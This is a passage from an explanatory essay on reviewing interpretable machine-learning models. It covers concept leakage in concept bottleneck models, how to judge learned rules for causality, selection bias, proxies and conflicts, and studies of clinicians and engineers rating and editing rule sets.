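The best evidence on false names comes from concept bottleneck models. These are neural networks that first predict human-named concepts, such as whether a tumour looks aggressive, and then decide from those predictions alone. People choose the names and label the training examples, but the network learns how to compute each concept from raw data such as images. It usually outputs a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. When that value carries information that the concept's name does not cover, researchers call it concept leakage.

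Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true answer to both was always no, and a decision based on those answers should have been right 50% of the time. The model was right 69% of the time. This leakage arose because the predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like a 4, which gives some information about which digit it is. The leakage did not come from training the concept part to help with the decision, because the researchers trained that part first, without odd/even labels.

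In a second experiment, they left out a concept that the decision needed. Each case had three independent random numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two of them were positive. The model had named concepts for only two of the numbers. If the true answers for those two agree, they settle the outcome, and if they differ, the outcome is a coin toss. Half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases are coin tosses, so a quarter of all positive-negative pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half in the AUC, so the best possible score from the two true answers is

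1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

A network given the true answers scored exactly that, but the concept bottleneck model scored 0.999 because its two concepts also carried information about the third number. The missing concept could be predicted from either concept alone with an AUC of about 0.75, when it should have been 0.5. Towell and Shavlik had described the same problem, but here the amount of hidden information can be measured. Adding an unnamed spare concept did not solve the problem, because the spare did not reliably capture the missing information.

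A rule network is better protected against this because an intermediate fact can only carry information from the facts that feed it, and a reviewer can list those. In the bank's network, a reviewer can see that postcode is an input to "stable income". This protection fails when an input is itself the output of a neural network, such as a score for the tone of an applicant's letter. The score may carry information about the applicant's education or ethnicity even if the rules are readable.

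### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a score for how much a concept gives away about the decision beyond what its true value would:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the concept's true value, ĉᵢ is the model's value for it, and y is the correct decision. I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the decision. A score of 0 means no measured leakage. A companion score measures leakage between concepts.

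The researchers compared two models that performed almost identically on the usual tests. One predicted the concepts with 99.3% accuracy and the decision with 99.0%, and the other with 99.5% and 99.1%. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, as an expert does when correcting a model's mistakes. After this change, the first model was as accurate as a decision stage trained on true concepts, but the second was about 30 percentage points less accurate. The second model's decision stage had come to depend on extra information in the predicted values, which the correction removed. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a name is true. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the researchers' leakage score and this shortfall in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was lowest on images of skin lesions. The score is useful for deciding which models to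 examine, but it can't replace the substitution test.

A model can also score low because it doesn't use its concepts to make the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model. One scored 0.0017 because it predicted the decision from the image instead of from its concepts, while the others scored between 0.05 and 0.11. Its concepts may have been named accurately, but reading them would not have told a reviewer how the model decided.

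*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a more intuitive check. It takes the concepts that should be least useful for the decision and compares how well their predicted values and their true values predict that decision. If the predicted values do much better, information has leaked into them. In one example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to classify a person as male. The check needs the true value of every concept, so it is hard to apply to names that an expert or a language model has suggested for facts nobody has measured. A language model's suggestions should at least get the same prediction and input-changing tests as an expert's.

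The simplest way to reduce leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before the decision, as described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding removes the intermediate probabilities that revealed the odd digits. Some leakage can remain, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about the data. Rounding would also discard real differences in a fact such as "low debt". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead limits which concepts may influence each other and the decision, and reports less leakage as a result. This resembles Straub's idea of training only within approved links.

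Not everyone wants to eliminate all leakage. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the decision can be useful, if well controlled, when the named concepts are incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that cutting off the side channel some models have around the concepts can make their decisions substantially worse. This is a fair objection to demanding zero leakage when a model's concepts do not cover the task. But it matters to a reviewer where the extra information goes. In a separate channel marked "other", it at least shows how much of the decision is unexplained, while inside "tumour grade" it misleads a doctor who trusts the name.

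### When a fact resists naming

If no proposed name fits a fact, the fact may be a mixture of things that can each be named, in which case the reviewer can split it. In the bank's network, regrouping the inputs separates "ability to repay" from the postcode without changing anyone's score, so the reviewer can judge the postcode on its own. For concept models, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing decisions made from probabilities with decisions made from yes-or-no values. If the probabilities work much better, the concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse, and an expert may be able to divide them into more useful ones.

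If the fact has a sensible name but its learned value does not fit, the bank can measure the fact instead. For example, it could replace the learned value of "stable income" with one calculated from twelve months of bank statements. If measuring every applicant would cost too much, it could measure a sample and train the fact to match the results. Measurement also helps when the network lacks a necessary fact. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Information about the spread could leak into "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason. If the spread were recorded separately, "tumour grade" would not need to carry that information.

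The remaining option is to delete the fact. This makes most sense when the decision barely depends on it, as with "conformation" in the DNA network. If the decision does depend on it, deletion may remove valid information along with the part nobody could name, and retraining may move that information into another fact. The reviewer should therefore retest the neighbouring names after retraining, including those that passed the first time.

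## Which associations should be removed, corrected, kept or added?

Once the facts in a rule network have reliable names, a reviewer can judge the rules that link them. For each rule, the reviewer asks why the link appears in the training data, whether it will hold where people will use the model, and whether the model is allowed to use it. The reviewer often has reason to correct or keep a rule instead of deleting it. A rule may need an extra condition or a better-defined fact, and some rules are worth keeping even though they aren't causal.

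### Why the link is in the data

A link can get into the training data in several ways. The table uses invented rules for a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan.

| Source of the link | Example | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| One fact affects the other | Low debt leaves more money for repayments | Keep |
| A common cause affects both | Careful people pay their phone bills on time and also repay loans | Keep if it holds for the bank's future applicants |
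| The bank selected its past borrowers | Borrowers without a job seem to repay well | Add the missing condition, or remove |
| The bank treated some borrowers differently | Borrowers with past arrears repay well because staff phone them every month | Keep only if the phone calls will continue |
| The fact appears after the decision | Loans that went to a debt collector were not repaid | Remove, or use the value on the application date |

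The debt-collection rule would probably be the most accurate in the network, but it is useless because no applicant has a debt collector for a loan the bank hasn't made yet. Facts from after the loan decision easily get into the training data when a database stores only the latest value of each field. Test cases from the same database have the same flaw, so a reviewer has to ask when each input is recorded.

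Selection is harder to spot. Suppose the bank has always lent to people with jobs, but has lent to people without jobs only if they had large savings. Of borrowers with large savings, 95% repay. Without large savings, 85% of people with jobs repay, and 60% of people without jobs would. If a fifth of the borrowers with jobs have large savings, their repayment rate is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% = 87%.

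The borrowers without jobs all have large savings, so 95% of them repay, and a program trained on these loans could learn that having no job is a good sign. If the bank then applies the rule to everyone, and only a tenth of the applicants without jobs have large savings, their repayment rate will be

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%.

If the bank recorded savings, the reviewer can correct the rule by adding "and has large savings". Otherwise, the reviewer should remove the rule. The asthma rule arose in a similar way, except that the hospitals' treatment of patients produced the pattern.

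### When a non-causal link is worth keeping

Straub says his design should keep out non-causal associations. Statisticians also use "spurious" to mean non-causal, according to *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024). But only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang surveyed on the subject used a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails on new data. Other complaints were that a correlation was irrelevant to the task, harmful, or unlike anything a person would use.

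Bell and Wang give an example of a non-causal link that is still useful. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so natural brightness could predict the tide reasonably well, even though lighting up a beach would not move the tide.

Doctors rely on such links all the time. Pneumonia causes a cough, and a cough doesn't cause pneumonia, but a diagnostic model that ignored symptoms would be very poor. A symptom rule can, however, change in strength from place to place. If D is the disease and S the symptom, the share of patients with the symptom who have the disease is

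P(D | S) = P(S | D) P(D) / [P(S | D) P(D) + P(S | not D) P(not D)].

Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia have a certain kind of cough, and so do 10% of other patients. On a ward where 20% of patients have pneumonia, the share of patients with this cough who have pneumonia is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. At a clinic where only 2% have pneumonia, it is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. The reviewer should keep the rule linking this cough to pneumonia at the clinic but re-estimate its strength from the clinic's patients.

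Causal rules are preferable because they should stay accurate under more kinds of change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that a causal model will generally predict as well after someone changes its inputs as before, while a non-causal model can be very wrong. For example, if every patient took cough medicine, the cough rule would miss many cases of pneumonia. Their method looks for models that predict equally well in several settings, such as under different experimental interventions. With high probability, the causal model is among them.

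Two studies support this argument. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a case study of lung cancer with three inputs: smoking, diet and lung volume. It treats lung volume as a collider, a variable that two others both influence, so including it can distort the estimated effect of smoking. Models with all three inputs predicted slightly better in a second observational study, but models with only smoking and diet predicted better in a randomised trial, where the researchers controlled an input. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) examined gene experiments in which researchers had altered a gene that predicted the target's activity without causing it. Using only predictors whose relationship with the target was stable led to less severe mistakes than pooling all the data.

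The strongest evidence against using only causal associations comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They compared models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. In every task, models that used all the available facts were more accurate than models that used only causal facts, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when tested in a new domain. They also tried algorithms that search for causal facts, but these either failed to run or chose facts that did no better.

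*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many non-causal facts in these datasets were stable across domains, so models naturally benefited from them. Several of the supposedly causal facts had a relationship with the outcome that changed between domains, which Nastl and Hardt had not checked before including them. The reply concludes that their results show the assumptions behind causal prediction failing, and do not properly test whether causal predictors generalise better. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help reviewers much, because they too have to pick out causal facts without knowing whether their effects are stable.

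For prediction, then, a non-causal link can be kept if it holds in the places where people will use the model. A reviewer can check this by running the rule separately on records from each hospital or bank branch. The reviewer has to name those places, because no correlation holds everywhere. Bell and Wang found that papers calling for generalisation rarely specify which new data the model should generalise to. They also describe a neural network that learned to predict pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position could help predict how common pneumonia was at each hospital. That could improve predictions at those hospitals, but it wouldn't help at a new one.

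When someone uses the model to choose an intervention, the reviewer should insist on causal links. The bank can use phone bills to predict repayment, but paying applicants' phone bills would not make them repay their loans. It isn't always obvious that a model will be used to choose an intervention. The pneumonia model predicted deaths, but doctors would have used the predictions to decide where to treat patients, which was an intervention. A link can also fail if people change a fact about themselves to get a better decision. Applicants who learn that the bank rewards a monthly salary could imitate one by arranging regular transfers into their own accounts.

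*Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2023) takes the stricter approach of removing links that predict a fact from its effects, even when the network is used for prediction. A program draws a graph of the links that a neural network has learned, experts cut those they consider anti-causal, and the program retrains the network without them, repeating the process until the experts accept the graph. At best, the resulting networks predicted 2.4 times as well as the comparison networks. Russo and Toni avoid anti-causal links because changing an effect does not necessarily change its cause, and because such links may be unstable. The first reason matters for choosing interventions, but only instability is a reason to drop a symptom from a prediction, and reviewers can test for instability.

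Reviewers can't assume that a rule learner will favour causal facts by itself. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compared an ordinary learner of yes-or-no conditions with a version designed to find causal ones. The ordinary learner found more causal facts than random selection would have on only two of six real datasets, while the causal version did so on four.

### A rule that needs another condition

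Sometimes the link is causal but the rule is too simple. Suppose a hospital has records of 800 younger and 200 older patients, and half of each group took a drug.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 younger | 300 of 400 (75%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| 200 older | 40 of 100 (40%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| All 1,000 | 340 of 500 (68%) | 295 of 500 (59%) |

The drug helps on average, but it lowers the recovery rate of older patients by 15 percentage points. A program that doesn't separate the age groups will learn that the drug helps.

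If the hospital follows this rule and gives the drug to 1,000 similar patients, 680 will recover. If the reviewer deletes the rule and the hospital stops using the drug, only 590 will recover, so deleting the rule would be worse than leaving it alone. If the reviewer instead adds the condition "and the patient is younger", 710 will recover (600 younger patients and 110 older ones).

The comparison is fair only if the patients who took the drug were otherwise similar to those who did not. If doctors gave it mainly to the sickest older patients, the 40% might be due to their illness. The difference could also be due to chance. If the drug had no effect on older patients, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would still appear about 3% of the time with 100 of them in each group. Such a gap is fairly convincing evidence if the reviewer already had a medical reason to suspect age. It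 is much weaker evidence if the reviewer searched 20 unrelated subgroups for an exception, because there would be about an even chance of finding at least one gap that unlikely by chance alone.

The condition is easy to add to a classical if-then rule, but training cannot add it to Straub's network. His rules take weighted averages, and a chain of weighted averages is still a weighted average of the original inputs. Taking the drug would therefore change the score by the same amount for every patient, whatever the weights. The builder would have to add a new input, such as "younger patient taking the drug".

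### Why deleting a protected fact leaves its proxies

The model must not use some links, even if they are causal and stable. Removing a protected fact, such as ethnicity, may have less effect than the reviewer expects.

Suppose a lender's past staff approved 70% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, although their finances were equally good. There are 500 applicants from each group, and 80% of group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20% of group B. The lender removes the group from the data and trains a model to copy the past approvals from the district alone. The north has 400 applicants from A and 100 from B, so its approval rate is

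(400 × 70% + 100 × 40%) / 500 = 64%.

In the south, where the numbers are reversed, it is 46%. The model gives each applicant the rate for their district, so the average score is

0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 46% = 60.4%

for group A and 49.6% for group B. The model has never seen the group, but it still reproduces 10.8 points of the original 30-point gap.

A model with more proxies can reproduce more of the gap. Suppose the data also record which type of school each applicant attended, with the same 80% and 20% split between the groups, and school is unrelated to district within each group. A model that uses both will have a gap of about 15.9 points. If the reviewer deletes only district, the gap will still be 10.8 points because the model can use school.

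Similarly, the oxygen ratio in the intensive-care study by Gennatas and colleagues was a proxy for whether a patient had a breathing tube, which the data did not record, although having a breathing tube is not a protected attribute.

The reviewer can measure proxies by training a separate model to predict the protected fact from the permitted ones, and by comparing the decision model's scores across groups. Both tests need the protected fact for at least a sample of people. A lender that erases it everywhere will find proxies harder to detect, so it should keep the fact out of the decision model and store it separately for checking, where the law allows.

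A strong proxy can sometimes be replaced rather than simply deleted. If a postcode affects the value of the house that secures a loan, the lender can replace the postcode with the house's valuation. This keeps the relevant information and removes some of the other information the postcode carries. The valuation may still differ between groups, so it needs the same test.

### Rules that overlap, conflict or have exceptions

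Judging rules one at a time can mislead the reviewer when several apply to the same case. Madzime and Meyer (2026), in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning*, give the example of a medical model with two rules, "fever predicts infection" and "rash predicts allergy". Both sound reasonable, but a doctor can't tell from them what the model will predict for a patient with a fever and a rash, because that depends on how the model settles conflicts between rules.

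Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, measured how common such conflicts are. They checked every pair of rules with different predictions in rule sets from two learning programs, Orange and Boomer. On average, both rules could apply to the same case in about 50% of Orange's pairs and 99% of Boomer's, though some of these logically possible cases may never occur in practice. Boomer creates overlaps on purpose, because it combines many rules to make accurate predictions, but a reviewer who reads one of its rules as a complete reason for a decision will usually be wrong.

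Siala and colleagues also prove that if a rule applies to a case and doesn't conflict with any other rule, its conditions are sufficient to explain the prediction. If the rules also contain no redundant conditions, the explanation has no unnecessary parts. Otherwise, working out a minimal explanation can be too hard to do by hand.

Redundant conditions can also waste a reviewer's time. In one of their examples, a rule requires a person to have a salary and be older than 10, but only people aged at least 18 can have a salary. A reviewer might argue for removing the age condition, but removing it would not change any prediction. Most of the classification trees they built with scikit-learn, a widely used toolkit, had conditions that were redundant because other rules covered the same cases. In the trees that had such conditions, they made up about a third of all conditions on average.

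People often read a more specific rule as an exception to a general one. Madzime and Meyer warn that this may only be the reader's interpretation. They say the reading is justified if, whenever two rules can apply to the same case and disagree, one contains all the conditions of the other plus at least one more. The more specific rule then takes precedence. "Fever predicts infection" and "fever with a rash predicts allergy" meet this condition, so a doctor can correctly read the second as an exception to the first.

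Exceptions can keep a rule from ever deciding a case. Suppose a model predicts infection for fever, allergy for fever with a rash, and allergy for fever without a rash. Every patient with a fever fits one of the two exceptions, so removing the general rule would change nothing. But if a reviewer leaves it in and deletes the exception for patients with a rash, the general rule will start deciding their cases. It is therefore safer to remove such rules before the review.

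Madzime and Meyer extracted rule sets that meet their condition from decision trees. On a breast-cancer dataset, 13 rules with 8 pairs of rules and exceptions were 94.6% accurate, compared with 95.7% for an unrestricted tree with 34 rules. On a bank-marketing dataset, 38 rules were 89.7% accurate, compared with 86.7% for a tree with 6,017 rules, but the smaller set missed more of the rare positive cases. That seems an acceptable drawback for a set that a person can read in full.

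However, an exception can meet the condition and still be false, as in "Pneumonia patients are at high risk, except those with asthma." Exceptions can also be unfair. Madzime and Meyer suggest that a learning program could keep protected facts out of exceptions, but an exception based on district could still affect mainly one ethnic group.

### Reword the fact, change the rule or make an exception

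When a model reaches a wrong conclusion, the reviewer has to find out which part caused it. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes three corrections to a system that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's policies. The system's rules come from the company's written guidelines and are not learned from past contracts. A language model answers true-or-false questions about a contract, and a logic program applies the rules to the answers. One rule flags a contract that treats spoken information as confidential without requiring written confirmation.

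In one case, the problem was the definition of a fact. The question was whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", so the language model could answer no for a contract that required marking but did not specify that time. The reviewers changed the question to whether the disclosing party had to mark the information, and did not change the rule. A bank might similarly find that its "stable income" fact counts only salaries paid on the first of the month.

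In another case, every answer was correct, but the rule combined them too broadly and flagged a clause that reviewers considered acceptable. They simplified the combination and tested it on several differently structured clauses to avoid fitting the rule only to the disputed one. Other rules could still use the facts they removed from this rule.

In the remaining case, both the facts and the rule were correct. Based on the contract as a whole, the lawyers decided that the flagged clause needed no action. They recorded an exception for that contract and kept the rule unchanged, because narrowing it might have made it miss problems in future contracts.

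The cases illustrate a method, which is to check the facts, then the combination, then the circumstances of the case, and to make the narrowest change that fixes the problem. Malik and colleagues do not report how much each correction changed the system's accuracy, so the cases don't show how much the method helps.

Reviewers of learned rules have a harder job because they have no written policy to compare a rule with. A rule can combine the facts exactly as the program learned to and still express a false association. Reviewers should also be more careful about making exceptions for single cases. If doctors keep overruling the drug rule for older patients, the rule probably needs a condition for age rather than an exception for each patient.

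## How does a reviewer find the suspect rules among many?

Reading rules one at a time becomes slow as their number grows. The fifteen clinicians in the intensive-care study by Gennatas and colleagues took 41 minutes on average to rate 126 rules, or about 20 seconds per rule. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, extracted 3,198 rules from a model that warns when a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. At 20 seconds each, one clinician would need more than 17 hours to rate them all, not counting time to investigate any.

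Automatic pruning shortens the list. Wang and colleagues used LASSO, a fitting method that sets many of the weights to zero, to reduce 3,198 rules to 389. Clinicians then reviewed the rules, and 180 remained after retraining. The model's F1 score combines the share of its alerts that are correct with the share of real events it catches, and a perfect score is 1. It rose from 0.48 to 0.52 after pruning and to 0.56 after the review and retraining. These scores are for patients at the Guangzhou hospital that supplied the training data. On patients from Boston, the final system scored 0.53, while the model the rules came from scored at most 0.48. The scores don't show how much of the rise from 0.52 to 0.56 came from the clinicians and how much from the retraining.

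Pruning can leave a strong spurious rule in place, as it did with the postcode rule in the earlier loan network, so the reviewer needs another way to find the rules most likely to be wrong.

### Rating rules without seeing the answer

Gennatas and colleagues used a method they call expert-augmented machine learning to find rules on which clinicians' judgments differed from patient records. They had records of 24,508 patients, each described by 17 facts such as age and heart rate. The program RuleFit built many small decision trees to predict death in hospital, turned the paths through the trees into about 2,000 rules, and used LASSO to select 126 of them. Each rule picks out the patients who meet all of its three to five conditions, such as being over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a low coma score.

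The clinicians saw the rules on a website in random order. For each rule, the site showed the typical values and ranges for the group of patients it described next to those for all patients. The clinicians then rated how belonging to the group affected the risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They did not see the group's actual death rate, so they could not simply agree with the data.

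The researchers ranked the rules twice from lowest to highest risk, once by the group's actual death rate and once by the clinicians' average rating. They then calculated

gap = rank in the records − rank by the clinicians.

A large negative gap means the clinicians thought the patients were in more danger than the records show. With ranks, experts don't have to estimate probabilities, which they often find difficult. But if many groups have similar death rates, a small difference in risk can move a rule up or down many places.

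A rule in Straub's network computes a weighted average and doesn't pick out a group, so a reviewer would have to create the groups. For example, a bank could ask lenders to rate applicants whose value for "stable income" is above 0.8, then compare the ratings with how many of those applicants repaid.

### One gap worked by hand

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to children in intensive care. Their model predicts whether a child's breathing tube can come out successfully within about 12 hours. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules, which the researchers ranked from the lowest chance of success to the highest.

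One rule covers children who needed fairly low pressure from the ventilator but had very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for an unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully alert one. The rule ranked 30th by the children's actual success rate and 4th by the clinicians' rating, so the gap is

30 − 4 = 26.

Digitale and colleagues then divided each gap by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, a measure of how much they disagreed with each other. For this rule it was 0.69, which gives

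26 / 0.69 = 37.7.

This was the second-largest score in absolute value. All the children had breathing tubes, which make the coma score hard to assess, so the clinicians may have worried about the low coma scores more than they should have.

Dividing by the standard deviation can change the order considerably. Another rule, for children who needed a lot of oxygen, had a gap of only 9, but the clinicians agreed so closely that its score was about 31. A third rule had a gap of 22 but scored only about 21 because the clinicians' ratings varied widely. Giving less weight to a divided panel makes sense, but the score becomes very large as the clinicians approach full agreement, and it can't be calculated if their ratings are identical.

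### What the largest gaps turned out to be

Gennatas and colleagues examined the twelve rules with the largest gaps, six in each direction.

| Patients the rules describe | Rules | Who put the risk higher | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coma score and a fairly low heart rate | 3 | Clinicians | Not settled |
| Old age without other serious problems | 2 | Clinicians | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
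| Very low coma score | 1 | Clinicians | Error in how the database recorded the score |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | 4 | Records | Clinicians underestimated these warning signs |
| High oxygen ratio | 2 | Records | The ratio was a proxy for a breathing tube |

The database gave the lowest possible coma score to patients with breathing tubes, because staff could not assess their responses. Of the 1,236 patients without a tube who had a score below 8, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube. Together, the two groups had a death rate of about 20%, so a very low score looked less dangerous in the records than it was. The researchers confirmed the coding with the team that maintains the database.

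The oxygen ratio became a proxy through the way the researchers filled in missing values. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and they gave all of these patients the average, 332.6. One of the disputed rules applied only above 336.7, so it excluded everyone with a filled-in value. About 60% of the patients with a measured ratio had a breathing tube, compared with about 6% of the others. With the death rates of 13% for patients with a tube and 4.6% for those without, the expected rate above the cut-off is

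0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% = 9.6%,

which is close to the 10% in the records. The clinicians had judged the ratio by what it means for the lungs, and their rating fitted the patients without tubes.

Three of the twelve gaps revealed problems in the data, and the researchers attributed six to mistakes by the clinicians. The other three also involved the coma score, so the same recording error may have contributed to them. If the researchers were right about the six, deleting all twelve rules would have removed at least as many good rules as bad ones.

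### Reducing the weight of disputed rules

The automatic form of the method nevertheless drops the rules with the largest gaps without checking which side was right. As described earlier, this lowered accuracy on held-back patients but raised it on recoded and later records.

A gentler version keeps every rule but makes it harder for a disputed one to have a large weight. When fitting the weights, the program multiplies the size of each rule's weight by a penalty:

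λ × (1 + γ × |gap| / (SD + 4M))

SD is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings for the rule, and M is the largest standard deviation for any rule. The setting λ controls the overall penalty, and γ controls how much the gap adds to it. If γ is 0, the ratings have no effect. Since SD lies between 0 and M, the denominator lies between 4M and 5M. Disagreement among the clinicians can therefore reduce the extra penalty by at most a fifth, and full agreement no longer causes a problem. This version gave similar results to dropping rules.

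The clinicians' ratings also reduced the number of patients needed for training. Gennatas and colleagues trained models on samples of the original records and tested them on the newer version of the database. Models that used only the rules with smaller gaps reached their best accuracy with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. Even with 6,400 patients, the smaller set of rules did better. But the advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the models on the newer version. The ratings seem to have helped by protecting the model against a change in the data, so they probably wouldn't reduce the number of patients needed at a hospital whose data stay the same.

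A hospital also can't choose the strength of the penalty by testing on held-back cases from its training data. The disputed rules still work on those cases, so ignoring the clinicians will give the best score, given enough cases. Gennatas and colleagues recommend using a separate set of cases for this choice, ideally from another institution.

Digitale and colleagues also tested at a second hospital, where the AUC rose from 0.791 with the original rules to 0.799 with the clinicians' help (95% confidence interval for the improvement, 0.002 to 0.013). Among children at the first hospital whose data had been held back for testing, it fell from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern matches the one in Boston, but the gain at the second hospital is small and comes from the best of several versions the researchers tried. The two hospitals also belong to the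 same health system.

### Tools for inspecting and editing rules

A rating survey can point to a suspect rule, but the reviewer also needs to see which cases the rule affects and what would happen if it changed. Researchers at IBM and the University of Michigan built a tool for this. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) calls it RulesLearner, and *HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) presents what appears to be the same interface under the name HEIDL.

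The reviewers had to choose rules that find sentences in business contracts about communication between the parties, such as "Notices may be transmitted electronically". A program had learned 188 rules from 28,174 sentences. Each rule combined conditions, for example that the verb is on a list with words such as "notify" and "transmit". The final model classifies a sentence as communication if it meets any approved rule.

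The tool sorts rules by how well they fit the training data and shows up to four correct and four incorrect matches for each. Before approving a rule, the reviewer can check how it would change the score of the set approved so far, since several rules may match the same sentences. In a "playground", the reviewer can add or drop a condition and see which sentences the rule gains or loses. The tool can also remove every rule containing a particular condition, although a condition that makes no sense in one rule may be reasonable in another. A bank could use this to remove all rules that include the postcode.

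Four engineers used the tool for about 30 minutes each. Two others had the same interface without the learned rules and had to write their own. The researchers tested the results on 1,259 sentences from non-IBM contracts.

| Model | F1 on the test sentences |
|---|---|
| All 188 learned rules with their weights | 0.67 |
| Rules written by an engineer with over 10 years' experience | 0.56 |
| Rules chosen by all four reviewers, combined | 0.55 |
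| Neural network | 0.44 |
| Rules selected automatically by training score | 0.41 |
| Rules chosen by one reviewer, on average | 0.32 |
| Rules written by an engineer with experience similar to the reviewers' | 0.22 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that reviewers can produce rules that work better on new contracts than a neural network does. The combined rules did, but the average reviewer's rules did worse than both the network and the automatic selection, and the unreviewed rules did better than any reviewer's. Each reviewer chose only 5 to 8 rules and no weights, which made the model much easier to read but less accurate.

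The scores for the combined rules match in both papers, so the papers seem to report on the same four reviewers and shouldn't count as independent studies. Finding the right expert helped more than combining reviews. One reviewer scored 0.55 alone, and adding everyone else's rules did not improve on that. Combining the other three reviewers' rules raised their score from at most 0.39 individually to 0.42.

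The weakest reviewer's rules scored 0.78 on the training sentences and 0.11 on the test. She had no particular experience with communication clauses, and the researchers suspect that she relied on the training score, which the tool always displayed. Another participant said, "To me trust is numbers!" Trusting the training score is risky when looking for spurious rules, because they fit the training data well. In the hospital studies, the clinicians gave their ratings before they could see such numbers.

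The tool also doesn't solve the problem of missing rules. Before building it, the researchers interviewed six specialists, who found it fairly easy to correct rules that matched the wrong sentences but much harder to think of other ways a contract might express the same thing.

*Editable Machine Learning Models?* describes another tool, the rule editor in EasyMiner, a web-based program for learning rules. Users can delete or create rules, change their conditions, reorder them, and test the edited list on a chosen dataset. The order matters because the first rule that fits a case determines the result. EasyMiner sorts rules by confidence (how often the rule is correct when it applies), then by support (how many cases back it up), and then by length, with shorter rules first. To move a rule, the user has to change its confidence or support. This is awkward for a serious review because the edited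 numbers no longer show how strong the evidence was.

The editor logs each edit and its time, which lets researchers see how people work. In early trials, online volunteers tended only to delete rules, which was the easiest operation, so the researchers then required several edits of each kind. The volunteers also had trouble connecting the model's accuracy with their edits, partly because they could not easily undo the last one. They were not experts, and specialists may behave differently. Still, a tool that makes deletion much easier than correction could lead a reviewer to delete rules that only need another condition.

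### Conflicts between approved rules

Rules that look sensible individually can still conflict, as the earlier fever and rash rules did. A set of 126 rules contains 7,875 pairs, far too many to compare by hand.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns an investor's preferences through conversation and recommends a portfolio, and it includes a review step that can help find suspect rules. Before the first conversation, the system learns rules from a survey about how groups of investors differ from the average. In one example, investors aged 55 and over score 12 points below average, on a 0–100 scale, for how far ahead they plan. If 80% of them are below the average, the rule gets a confidence of 0.8. By default, the system creates a rule only if the group makes up at least 5% of the survey and differs from the average by at least 10 points.

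A language model then turns each rule into one English sentence. The person setting up the system can accept, edit or drop the rule, and the system records the choice. The reviewer can also change the numbers behind the sentence, including the rule's confidence and how strongly it affects the starting assumptions about an investor. The system rejects any edit that mentions an undefined preference or puts a number outside its permitted range. The sentences make the rules easier to read, but the language model could describe a rule wrongly, so a reviewer should compare each sentence with the conditions and numbers behind it.

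After the reviewer has decided on each rule, the checkpoint can show which groups would trigger each approved rule. Suppose one rule lowers the expected risk tolerance of older investors and another raises it for people who own cryptocurrency. Both sound reasonable, but they conflict for a 60-year-old who owns cryptocurrency. A reviewer who saw this group listed under both rules could decide which should take precedence, or write a separate rule for older cryptocurrency owners. The same view can also reveal redundant rules.

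Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE's recommendations on simulated investors but did not test whether the checkpoint helps people find bad rules. The argument for the checkpoint is therefore based on its design.

### Which rules to review first

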